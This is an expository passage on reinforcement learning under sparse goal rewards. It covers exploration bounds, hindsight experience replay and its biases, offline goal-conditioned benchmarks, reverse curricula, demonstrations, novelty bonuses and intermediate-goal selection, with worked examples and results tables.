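Over a whole run the V terms cancel in pairs, as in potential-based shaping, apart from a small correction for moves that leave the agent in the same state, so the sum falls by about 1 per step. No value can fall below its true level, which is minus the number of steps in the shortest route to the goal after that choice. This limits the total fall and therefore the number of steps. With n states there are at most about n² different moves, and no shortest route is longer than n steps, so the limit is on the order of n³.

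For the chain with 20 correct moves, the true levels add up to −210 for the advancing actions and −420 for the returning ones. With up to 20 more for moves that leave the agent at the start, the agent needs at most 650 moves, compared with an average of 2.1 million for random movement. With 40 correct moves, the limit is 2,500, compared with an average of 2.2 trillion.

This speed-up does not require changing the task, because a discounted penalty per step and a discounted reward on arrival rank all policies in the same order, as the section on different goal rewards showed. Alternatively, the designer can keep the reward of 1 at the goal and start every value at 1 instead of 0. The value of a tried action then falls to γ, while the values of untried actions stay at 1. Koenig proves that this also reduces the worst case to O(n³), which fits Wiewiora's finding that shaping and starting values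 are interchangeable. Neither change requires the designer to know anything about the environment, because both treat all non-goal states the same.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that each action always has the same result, that the agent can tell which state it is in, and that it can reach every state from every other. The last condition rules out traps, which are states the agent cannot leave. An agent that prefers whatever it has not tried will eventually enter a trap if it can reach one, so the advice suits a robot that can destroy itself poorly.

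Even when all the conditions hold, n³ can be large. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe an environment in which any method that starts without knowledge may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, which is 166,650 steps for 100 states. Most wrong actions there send the agent back to states it already knows, and it has to pass through them again before it can try anything new.

No method has a better worst case over all environments, but an agent that learns a map can do much better in some of them because it can plan the shortest known route to the next untried action. Koenig and Simmons show that Q-learning may need 62,475 steps in one environment with 101 states, while a version with a map needs at most 3,974.

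When an action's outcome depends on chance, a few unlucky results can also push its estimated value below its true value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try it again. Lim and DeJong tested this in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, using a chain with a goal at each end. Reaching the goal worth 10 required the right action at every step, and even that action sent the agent back to the start one time in five. The other goal was worth 1 and was much easier to reach.

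Agents that started with low values soon settled on the poor goal and took extremely long to leave it, even though they chose a random action one time in ten. Choosing entirely at random worked better. Agents that started with high values learned faster, by a factor that grew exponentially with the chain's length. Lim and DeJong also prove that high starting values and a small, constant learning rate are likely to keep the estimates from falling far below the true values. But they do not derive a limit on the learning time from this, and in some environments no low limit exists. For example, if the advancing action in the earlier chain worked only four times in five, even a perfect agent would need about 430 moves on average for n = 20 and about 37,600 for n = 40.

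The largest doubt concerns neural networks. A table stores each value separately, so lowering one doesn't change the others. A network that learns to expect −1 after one action tends to lower its estimates for similar actions too, including untried ones, which weakens the preference for new actions. This may partly explain why the agents that Vasan and colleagues trained with −1 per step learned more slowly than those trained on the other two rewards. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, offer their results as guidance for practical work, and the step penalty is easy to try. But the n³ bound is a theorem about tables, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for a robot that learns from camera images.

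### After the first success

After the first success under a goal reward, one-step Q-learning changes the value of only the last action before the goal. Each later success carries the value back by one more state, as on the small grid. In the chain with 20 correct moves, the agent has learned the correct move only in the last state after one success and still moves at random in the other 19. It needs 20 successes to learn the whole route.

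In this chain, later successes come much faster. Once the agent has learned the last action, it only has to find 19 correct moves by chance, which takes half as long. Each further success halves the time again. All 20 successes take about 4.2 million moves on average, and the first accounts for half of that.

In practice the signal also gets weaker as it spreads. Most learners move a value only part of the way towards each new estimate, because a single result may be misleading. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first success raises the last action's value to 0.1. The second success raises the previous action's value to about 0.01, and the third raises the value of the action before that to about 0.001. Any value above zero is enough to guide an agent that stores its values in a table, but in a neural network a difference of 0.001 can easily be lost in the network's errors.

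*Multi-step* updates speed this up. Instead of looking one step ahead, the agent adds up the rewards it actually received over the next m steps and uses its estimate only for what comes after them:

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(m−1)R_m + γ^m V(s_m).

With m = 5, each success can extend the known part of the route by five states, so four successes are enough for the 20-move chain. An agent that uses Monte Carlo updates, which are based on the return from the whole episode, can give a value to every action on the path after a single success.

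Longer updates also give credit to actions that didn't help. Suppose the agent returns to the start by mistake and reaches the goal 100 moves later. At γ = 0.99, a Monte Carlo update credits the mistake with a return of about 0.37. The agent would need many more episodes to learn that other actions lead to the goal sooner.

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, compared the two extremes of update length, one-step and Monte Carlo, on an eight-by-eight grid. The agents used a small neural network and trained to reach any square from any other, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Over the last 100 of 500 training episodes, agents with one-step updates reached the goal 44 per cent of the time, and agents with Monte Carlo updates 22 per cent. The comparison did not include updates of intermediate length, which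 might have done better than either.

An agent can also store its past moves and repeat the updates on them. If it replays a successful run backwards, even one-step updates carry the value back to the start. But Koenig notes that replay does nothing before the first success, because all the stored rewards are zero.

### How much a pass or a fail can tell

Information theory gives a way to measure how little the agent learns from the outcome of each episode. If an agent succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

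H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

At a success rate of 0.001, a success provides about 10 bits of information and a failure about 0.0014, because the agent already expects to fail. Most of the information comes from the rare successes.

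We can check these numbers on the chain. Suppose the agent has to choose all 20 moves in advance and then learns only whether they led to the goal. The right route is one of 2^20, so identifying it takes 20 bits. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million times and provides about 0.00002 bits of information. The agent needs about a million attempts on average to succeed, and together they provide about 21 bits, slightly more than the 20 required.

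The calculation limits only what an agent can learn from the reward, so an agent that learns from the reward alone can't be quick. The agent with the step penalty solves the same chain in at most 650 moves because it also learns from the states it sees after each move. Its reward is always −1 before the first success and so provides no information until then. A method that makes better use of everything else the agent observes can therefore do far better than the calculation suggests.

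### Rare rewards and hard tasks

The corridor and the chain with 20 correct moves each have 40 possible transitions, one of which leads to the goal, so both have a reward density of one in forty under the definition in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. An agent moving at random needs 420 moves on average to reach the goal in the corridor and 2.1 million in the chain.

The paper shows that random exploration can succeed less often even as the density of rewarded transitions rises. On a small grid, 3 of the 101 possible transitions led to the goal. The researchers blocked between one and four of the unrewarded transitions, which raised the density, and random exploration then reached the goal less often. The density rose only from 0.0297 to 0.0309, so this is a small demonstration, but it shows that success depends on which transitions are available.

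Catacora Ocana and colleagues define sparsity differently, as a very low chance that an agent acting at random will receive a reward. This definition does separate the chain from the corridor, and it also covers nearby rewards that are available only briefly. But a designer can't work out this chance from the reward function alone and has to estimate it by running an untrained agent, as Vasan and colleagues did when they counted early hits.

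*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* also studies tasks in which the agent must pass through a bottleneck to reach the goal. Its main example is a grid game in which four agents must reach exits beyond laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so the others can cross, but it dies if it enters a beam of another colour. The agents receive 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit, −1 for dying, and nothing for blocking or crossing a beam.

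The researchers trained five algorithms on this game for four million steps, with 16 runs each. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, generate intermediate goals, but neither did better than a simple method without such goals. MASER picks states with a high estimated return, which can't help when crossing the beams has not yet led to a reward in any run. All five algorithms learned the task when the researchers added a potential-based reward for crossing.

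In a smaller version of the game, the researchers delayed this extra reward by zero to four steps after each crossing. The number of rewards stayed the same, but the agents did better the sooner the reward came. A delay of a few steps therefore hurt performance even when agents received the reward regularly.

These tasks are also difficult because one agent has to wait in a beam while the others cross, and all of them are learning at once. The results don't show how much of the difficulty a single agent would face. But they suggest that, for any goal reward, a designer can ask which steps every successful run has to include and how likely the agent is to take all of them by chance.

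### How trained agents fail

Success on some goals doesn't mean the agent has learned to reach others. After training, Dash turned off all random choices and tested every combination of start and goal on the eight-by-eight grid. The success rate averaged 44 per cent but ranged from 26 to 67 per cent among 20 agents with identical settings. More practice with the harder goals near the edges barely changed the average.

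With no randomness in the agent or the grid, each square leads to exactly one next square for a given goal. The agent must therefore reach the goal, stop against a wall or go round in a loop for ever. Dash traced all of these paths for every goal and agent, including agents trained with Monte Carlo updates, on a twelve-by-twelve grid and on a grid with a narrow passage. The 7,760 resulting maps fell into four groups:

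| Where the paths lead | Share of maps | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly to the goal | 17.4% | 94% |
| Mostly to one other place or loop | 54.1% | 7% |
| To several different places | 24.5% | 24% |
| Divided in other ways | 4.0% | 55% |

In most failures, therefore, the agent went to another part of the grid where the network's estimates were too high and stayed there, rather than running out of time on the way to the goal. One agent reached a certain square from every starting point but usually failed to reach the square diagonally next to it, because most of its paths led to another part of the grid.

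Dash predicts many of these failures by counting how many of the goal's direct neighbours lead into it. If none do, the agent can't reach the goal from anywhere. If no more than half do, the agent usually succeeds from less than a quarter of the starting squares. On the main grid, 92 per cent of the goals this rule marked as failures were actual failures, and it found 93 per cent of all failures. But an agent that steps into the goal from every neighbouring square can still get caught in a loop further away.

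We would expect this pattern if value spreads backwards from the goal and has not yet spread far. The agents had only 500 training episodes for 64 possible goals, or about eight per goal. With one-step updates, 36 per cent of the training episodes succeeded, so the agents had reached each goal about three times on average. Dash's maps probably describe agents early in training better than agents that have learned from many successes.

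## Learning from failed attempts by changing the goal

An agent that misses its goal still ends up somewhere, and its actions show one way to get there. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns little except that the shot failed, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. *Relabelling* means treating a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. A failed episode then contains a success for the new goal, and the designer doesn't have to supply a measure of progress.

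### One value function for many goals

An agent has to learn about many goals at once to learn from relabelled episodes. The value table for the sixteen-square floor applies only to an exit in the top right corner. If the exit moved, every value could change. The agent could keep a separate table for each of the sixteen possible exit squares, but a robot arm has far too many possible targets for that.

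In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed a single function V(s, g) that estimates the return from state s when the goal is g. To train it, they factored the observed values into a vector for each state and a vector for each goal, then learned to predict these vectors from the states and goals. The function also worked for goals absent from its training. A *goal-conditioned policy* likewise takes the goal as an input, so one network can be used for many goals.

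Giving the learner the goal as an input doesn't make its first success come sooner. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, found that such a learner no longer learned anything in six dimensions, where it almost never landed within the tolerance of the goal by chance.

### Hindsight experience replay

Andrychowicz and colleagues combined goal-conditioned values with relabelling in 2017 and named the method hindsight experience replay. It works as follows:

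1. The agent receives a goal g and acts on it for a whole episode.
2. It stores every transition, with the goal g and the reward.
3. For each transition, it picks one or more new goals from the states it reached later in the episode.
4. It recomputes the reward for each new goal and stores another copy of the transition with that goal in place of g.
5. It trains on random batches that mix the original and relabelled copies.

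Step 4 is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. For example, changing a robot's destination doesn't change how slippery the floor is.

The researchers' first test was a bit-flipping task. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent has n moves to turn a random starting row into a random target row. A move earns a reward of 0 if it produces the target and −1 otherwise. Here is a failed four-bit episode that starts at 0000 and has the target 1011. The last column gives the rewards after the target is relabelled as the final state, 1001.

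| Move | Bit flipped | New state | Reward for target 1011 | Reward for target 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | first | 1100 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | second | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | fourth | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

With the original target, all four rewards are the same, so the agent can't tell a good move from a bad one. With the new target, it learns that flipping the fourth bit of 1000 produces 1001. If the agent also relabels each earlier move with the state it produced, every move in the episode becomes a success for some target.

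The episode takes a poor route to 1001 because the agent flipped the second bit and then flipped it back. An agent that copied its relabelled episodes would repeat this detour. Q-learning avoids it by valuing each action according to the best action available afterwards. Once the agent has learned from other episodes that flipping the first bit of 0000 gives 1000, it prefers the two-move route.

DQN solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and easily solved it for up to 50 with relabelling. An untrained agent sees at most 13 new rows per episode out of the 8,192 that 13 bits allow, so it hits the target at most about once in 630 episodes. With 50 bits, that falls to at most about once in 22 trillion episodes. No agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of the possible 50-bit rows, so the network must have learned something close to a general rule, such as flipping any bit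 that differs from the target. Few real tasks have such a simple rule. The researchers note that a distance reward would solve this task.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

In the main experiments, a simulated arm with seven joints learned three tasks. In the first, the arm kept its fingers locked and had to push a box to a target on the table. The second was the sliding puck task described earlier, and in the third the arm had to grasp a box and hold it at a target in the air. The arm learned with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements, and the reward was −1 until the object was close enough to its target.

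DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. With a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, it made some progress on sliding and none on the others. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. For lifting, however, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers couldn't train the arm otherwise. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

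Relabelling also helped when the goal was the same in every episode. The agent learned about the other places where the box ended up, and this knowledge carried over to the intended goal. Learning was faster still when the goals varied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues advise training on many goals even if the designer cares about only one.

Hindsight Experience Replay compared four ways of choosing the new goals: the final state of the episode, random states from later in the episode, random states from anywhere in the episode, and random states from the whole of training. All but the last solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly. Only random later states also solved sliding almost perfectly, and they worked best with four or eight relabelled copies of each original transition. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the training data kept its original goals.

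Finally, they ran the lifting policy on a real arm, with a separate network estimating the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained on exact positions, and small errors in the estimates made it fail. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a policy trained only on a pass-or-fail reward could work outside the simulator.

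### Distance rewards on the same tasks

The researchers then replaced the pass-or-fail reward with rewards of the form

r = λ|g − x|^p − |g − x′|^p,

where x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the move. With λ = 0, the agent is penalised for the remaining distance, and with λ = 1 it is rewarded for progress. None of the versions they tried solved any of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the rewards, capping large distances and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object didn't help either. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply here, because these rewards replaced the goal reward instead of adding to it.

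Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the agent maximises the sum of distance-based rewards over the episode, which is very different from the success test of whether the object is near the target at the end. The other is that a distance reward penalises clumsy attempts, which discourages exploration. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

A short calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose the box is 20 centimetres from its target and an untrained arm knocks it 5 centimetres in a random direction. The squared distance starts at 400 and averages 20² + 5² = 425 after the knock. Touching the box therefore lowers the reward on average until the arm has some control over where the box goes. Under the pass-or-fail reward, a bad push gets the same reward as doing nothing.

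Later results were less one-sided. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on similar arm tasks and on a simulated hand with 24 joints. This time, agents with relabelling learned from distance rewards too, though they did better with pass-or-fail ones. Agents without relabelling usually learned more easily from distance rewards. Plappert and colleagues think the pass-or-fail value function is simpler to learn because it only has to separate success from failure. They add that a distance reward favours direct routes, even when the hand should first get a proper grip.

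### What the method requires

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that the method assumes a binary reward for each goal and a known function that gives the goal each state achieves. For the pushing task, this function returns the box's position. The designer also needs a success test that a program can rerun on stored data for any goal, which rules out relying on a person to watch each attempt and press a button. Any flaw in the test carries over to the relabelled data, so an arm that moves the table would earn relabelled successes for doing so.

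The choice of function matters a great deal. Many recent systems treat the whole state as the goal, so the designer doesn't have to choose a function, but the test for success becomes much stricter. To repeat a state in which a cube lay in a certain place, the robot would also have to repeat its own posture and speed. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, instead pair each relabelled goal with a randomly chosen set of the parts of the state that must match. Across simulated manipulation tasks and several learning algorithms, average success rose from 24.5 per cent with full-state goals to 55.0 per cent with this method. It reached 60.6 per cent with a function that the designer had fitted to the task. In a simple maze, where the state is nearly all position, the three approaches scored about the same.

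The third requirement is an *off-policy* learner, which can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen. Q-learning and DDPG can do this. PPO and other *on-policy* methods assume that the data come from the current policy pursuing the given goal, and relabelling breaks that assumption. *Hindsight Policy Gradients* (Rauber, Ummadisingu and colleagues, 2017) corrects for this by weighting each reward by how much more or less likely the agent's actions would have been under the new goal. The weight is a product over all the steps so far, so it can become extremely small. If each of 20 actions were half as likely under the new goal, the weight would be about one in a million. Rauber and colleagues found that the plain version of this correction learned unstably, so they rescaled the weights across episodes, which introduces some bias.

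### When the achieved goals teach too little

Relabelling can only teach an agent about states it has visited. In the chain described earlier, where each mistake sends the agent back to the start, 100 random moves typically take it about six states along. Relabelled episodes can teach it to return to those six states, but not which action is correct in the fifteenth. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe relabelling as an implicit curriculum because the states an agent reaches tend to become harder to reach as it improves, but the method does not direct the agent towards new states.

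Relabelling can also fail when the agent must move an object. If the gripper never touches the box, the box stays where it started, and every relabelled goal is that starting position. All actions then count as successes, and the agent learns nothing about pushing. In the 2017 experiments, the gripper started directly above the area where the box lay, which made accidental contact likely. Romio (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, added ordinary relabelling to a hierarchical learner, which builds its behaviour from shorter skills. Success on manipulation tasks stayed below 11 per cent, but it reached up to 90 per cent when the agent also received relabelled goals for the position of its gripper. However, the designer had to know that moving the gripper to the object matters.

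Distant goals remain hard even with plenty of data. In *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) use relabelling in every method they compare, and note that value estimates become less reliable as goals get further away. Their method uses a planner during training to supply intermediate goals, and rewards the policy for reaching these as well as the final goal. It had the best average over five simulated environments, but the planner was made by hand and depended on knowledge of the environment.

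### Mistaking luck for skill

Relabelling can also teach an agent the wrong values when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a risky step leads to the exit with probability 0.25 and otherwise to a trap. An agent aiming for the exit takes this step 100 times, reaches it 25 times and falls into the trap 75 times. The original data give the correct estimate of 0.25.

Now the agent adds four relabelled copies of each transition. The copies of the 75 failures have the trap as their goal, so they add no evidence about the exit. The copies of the 25 successes keep the exit as their goal, which adds 100 successes. The agent therefore has 125 successes in 200 transitions for the exit, and estimates the chance of reaching it at 0.625. At γ = 0.95, a safe route of twelve steps is worth 0.57, so the agent takes the risky step, although its true value is less than half that of the safe route.

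Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias and describe the result as a tendency to "run red lights", which a car trained with relabelling did in one of their simulations. Blier and Ollivier give a more extreme case, in which one action moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling treats that action as a good way to reach whichever state results, so the agent learns to choose the action every time. Blier and Ollivier also prove that relabelling causes no such bias in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from every starting state. This helps explain relabelling's success on simulated arms.

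In a continuous space, an achieved goal almost never exactly matches the one the agent was given, which in theory removes the bias for that goal. But a neural network shares what it learns between nearby goals, so the bias can return.

Schramm and colleagues correct it by estimating how likely the agent is to reach each goal and giving less weight to lucky transitions. They also replay transitions with random goals, so that failures stay in the data. In a simulated task where a robot throws a ball and wind may blow it off course, the success rate rose from 55 to 75 per cent. On a real wheeled robot facing an unreliable short cut, the corrected method reached six of ten goals and ordinary relabelling reached four, a difference too small to mean much. The two methods performed equally well on the deterministic arm tasks. The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

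This bias matters especially when the designer doesn't know the environment well, because they may be unable to check in advance whether luck affects the outcome. Plappert and colleagues had not seen the problem in practice by 2018, but their tasks were simulations with little randomness.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Because relabelling works on stored data, an agent can learn without acting. In *offline goal-conditioned learning*, it receives a fixed set of recorded runs with no rewards and must learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. Every recorded state can serve as a goal for the steps before it. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive.

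Much of this work now uses the benchmark *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has 85 datasets of simulated movement, manipulation and drawing. Some tasks take about 3,000 steps. Others require *stitching*, or joining parts of different runs into a route that no single run contains. For example, an agent that has seen cubes moved only one at a time may have to move two in a row.

The best results on the longest tasks come from methods that shorten the chain of estimates between a state and a distant goal. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use the fact that a route of T steps has the value γ^T. If the route passes through a state w, then

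V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g).

Their method, DCRL, splits a recorded run in half repeatedly until only single steps remain, then learns the values of the shortest pieces first. A run of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of combining, while one-step updates need more than a thousand. A second update uses goals from other runs to find shorter routes by stitching. These are the success rates, in per cent, on five of the hardest tasks, with SHARSA, a hierarchical method, as the best earlier one on average:

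| Task | One-step updates | Multi-step updates | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13 | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 55 | 64 |

The order of learning was crucial. When Jeon and Lee trained on the longest pieces first, success in the maze fell from 93 to 18 per cent. The cube tasks are shorter than the maze but much harder for DCRL, so distance can't be the only thing that makes a task hard.

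DCRL also assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state, because the product rule generally fails otherwise. Park and colleagues note that many offline methods make this assumption and become too optimistic when it is false. They describe accounting for chance while still breaking long routes into parts as an open problem. An offline agent can't try the route during training, so the error may not appear until someone uses the policy.

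### Relabelling with words

When the goal is an instruction such as "put the green container in the bowl", no simple function gives the instruction that a failed attempt satisfied. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to describe what the robot did in a video of a failed attempt, for example putting a roll of tape in the bowl, or to report that nothing meaningful happened. The description becomes the new instruction, and a second query checks every attempt in the same group against it.

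Xu and colleagues use GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If all of them fail, all the scores are zero and the policy doesn't change. GRPO is also on-policy, so relabelled attempts need a correction. The full correction was useless here because the median weight was about two in a trillion. The researchers corrected each step separately instead, which introduces a small bias but keeps the weights close to 1.

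On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, relabelling matched the final performance of plain GRPO with about a fifth of the attempts. It also did better than GRPO with a learned reward for progress towards the original instruction. On a real robot arm, relabelling raised the success rate from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, while plain GRPO reached 22 per cent. Vision-language models often misjudge attempts, but in the simulated tasks the simulator still provided the reward for the original instruction, so a wrong label could mislead the policy only through the extra tasks.

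*AgentHER* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. It rewrites the request so that a failed run becomes a correct response to it. It keeps the result only if the run's observations support every factual claim in the new request and two separate model judges are confident that the run matches the request.

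## Guiding exploration towards a goal never yet reached

Relabelling alone can't lead an agent to a goal far beyond the states it has visited. Other methods influence where the agent goes next without changing what counts as success. They start episodes near the goal, show the agent a solution, reward it for visiting new states or give it easier goals to practise on. Most of them need some extra knowledge about the task or the environment, which the designer of a goal reward hoped to do without.

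### Starting near the goal

Suppose the designer can place the agent anywhere in the chain that needs 20 correct moves. The agent first starts one move from the goal, and after each success it starts one move further back. If a wrong move ends the attempt, the agent has only one new move to guess at each stage, and it fails once on average before guessing right. It learns the whole chain in about 230 moves, while an agent moving at random from the usual start needs 2.1 million to reach the goal once.

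Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an automatic method:

1. Place the agent in a known goal state, let it take random actions for a short time, and store the states it passes through.
2. Train the policy from these states, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.
3. Keep the starting states from which the agent succeeds sometimes but not always.
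4. Take random actions from those states to find new ones, add some older starting states so that the agent doesn't forget them, and repeat.

Generating new starting states with random actions ensures that each one is physically possible, whereas adding random numbers to an arm's joint angles could put its gripper inside another object.

In one task, the agent must slide a ring down to the bottom of a peg. When it is rewarded for bringing the ring close to the bottom, it learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top. Working backwards avoids this problem because training begins with the ring already in place.

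The designer must be able to start an episode from any state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a real robot. The designer must also know at least one goal state. Finally, random actions must be able to lead from the goal to the normal starting states and back. The chain fails this last condition in practice, because every wrong move leads straight back to the start. Random actions near the goal would not find the states a little further away, so the designer would have to list them by hand.

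Even when the conditions hold, the starting states may spread in an unhelpful direction. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-Biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the 2017 method on a robot arm that had to move a ring from one peg to another. The starting states spread into the free space above the pegs instead of towards the peg where the ring began, and the success rate stayed below about 35 per cent.

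The BVER method works from both ends. It moves the starting states outwards from the goal and gives the agent practice goals that move outwards from the normal start. To explore, it picks a random point in the space and takes random actions from the stored state nearest to it. States at the edge of the explored region are the nearest stored states to the largest number of unexplored points, so BVER picks them most often. Half the time, it instead picks a point that the other side has already solved, which draws the two sides together.

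This table gives the number of training iterations each version needed to reach a 75 per cent success rate:

| Task | From both ends | Outwards from the start only | Outwards from the goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-shaped maze | 800 | 1,100 | never |
| Ring from peg to peg | 120 | never | never |
| Four-legged robot climbs onto a 0.7 m box | 3,800 | never | 3,800 |
| Four-legged robot climbs down from a 0.7 m box | 400 | 600 | 2,800 |

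When exploration on the box runs in only one direction, starting from the top always works better. Pfammatter and colleagues attribute this to gravity, since random actions carry a robot over the edge and down far more easily than up. A designer who doesn't understand the environment can't tell in advance which end is easier, so exploring from both is safer. BVER still needs a simulator that can start from any state, and the designer has to define the region to explore and how to measure distance in it.

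### Adding demonstrations

A demonstration takes the agent to the goal at once. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), Nair, McGrew and colleagues combined demonstrations with hindsight relabelling to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks. They mixed demonstrated steps into every training batch and added a penalty that pulls the policy's action π(s) towards the demonstrated action a:

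‖π(s) − a‖², counted only where Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)).

The condition switches the penalty off wherever the agent estimates that its own action is better than the demonstrated one. A clumsy demonstration can therefore help early in training without holding the agent back later. The method also starts some episodes from demonstrated states, which serves the same purpose as working backwards from the goal. It solved tasks that neither plain reinforcement learning nor copying could solve alone, and the agent often outperformed the demonstrator.

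Pfammatter and colleagues compared BVER with two methods that start episodes from demonstrated states. On the 0.7 m box, both of these methods solved the task in about 1,600 iterations, while BVER took about 4,000 to reach 90 per cent success. The policies trained from demonstrations performed less well when the robot started in a different place or facing a different way, probably because their training included few states away from the demonstrated route. The demonstrations came from policies already trained with BVER, so they would not be available to someone starting from scratch.

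Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can do the task at least once. This is reasonable for stacking blocks, but it rules the method out for tasks that nobody has solved.

### Paying for novelty

A designer who can't demonstrate the task can pay the agent a bonus for visiting states it has rarely seen. In the simplest version, the reward becomes

r + β/√N(s),

where r is the goal reward, N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and β is a weight. With β = 0.1, the first visit to a state earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The bonus lacks the potential-based form, so it can change which policy is best while it is large. As the agent returns to the same states, the bonus fades and the goal reward again determines the best policy.

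Counting doesn't work when almost every camera image is new. Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common substitute called random network distillation. One network f has fixed random weights, and a second network f̂ learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the copying error,

‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²,

which tends to be large in unfamiliar states because the second network has not trained on them.

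These bonuses greatly improved results in Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which DQN never scored. Methods based on approximate counts set new records, and in 2018 random network distillation became the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Irrelevant randomness can defeat a novelty bonus. The standard example is a television showing static, where every image is new. If the agent counts each image as a separate state, the bonus never fades. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, watching the screen forever yields a discounted return of 10, ten times a goal reward of 1. To prevent this, the designer has to know which parts of the state to ignore.

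Novelty can also be too weak a guide when nothing distracts the agent. Park, Son and colleagues (2026) report in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* that random network distillation and a curiosity method had no successes in a billion steps on a task that required stacking eight cubes. There are far more new ways to scatter eight cubes than to stack them, and a novelty bonus rewards both.

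### Choosing intermediate goals

An agent that knows its target can practise on easier goals that lie in the right direction. *DISCOVER* chooses one of these for each episode from the states that the agent has already reached. The agent tries to reach the chosen state, then acts at random until the episode ends. If s₀ is the starting state and g* the target, the method picks the state g with the highest score

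α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)].

The reward is −1 per step, so V is the negative of the estimated number of steps between two states. V is the average of separate estimates from several networks, and σ measures how much those estimates differ. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can reach but has not yet mastered, and the second favours goals that seem close to the target or whose distance from it is uncertain.

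Here is an example with three candidate goals and β = 1:

| Candidate | Steps from the start | Steps to the target | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 5 ± 0 | 40 ± 5 | −20 | −8 |
| Edge of the known region, towards the target | 20 ± 4 | 25 ± 6 | −17.5 | −16.3 |
| Edge of the known region, away from the target | 20 ± 4 | 55 ± 6 | −32.5 | −19.3 |

At α = 0.5, the agent practises on the edge nearer the target, but at α = 0.9 it stays with the easy goal. The method raises α when the agent misses too many of its practice goals and lowers it when the agent reaches too many, to keep the success rate near half.

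Choosing practice goals with the target in mind matters most in large spaces. A maze with ten cells per side has a hundred cells in two dimensions and a million in six. In randomly generated mazes with more than three dimensions, methods that practised on new but reachable goals without considering the target failed to reach it within 50 million steps, while *DISCOVER* succeeded in up to six dimensions. Several methods without practice goals, including some based on curiosity, never reached the target even in the easier versions of the maze and robot tasks.

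A theorem supports these results under strong assumptions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes before the agent can reach the target grows at most in proportion to Dd²/κ³, where D is the distance from the start to the target, d is the number of features that describe the values, and κ measures how far beyond its known goals the agent can safely reach. The size of the whole space does not appear in this bound. But the proof assumes that the true values are linear in known features, and that practice on one goal gives the agent noisy information about the remaining distance to the target. The agent has never travelled that distance, so in practice its estimate of the distance depends on how well the networks generalise.

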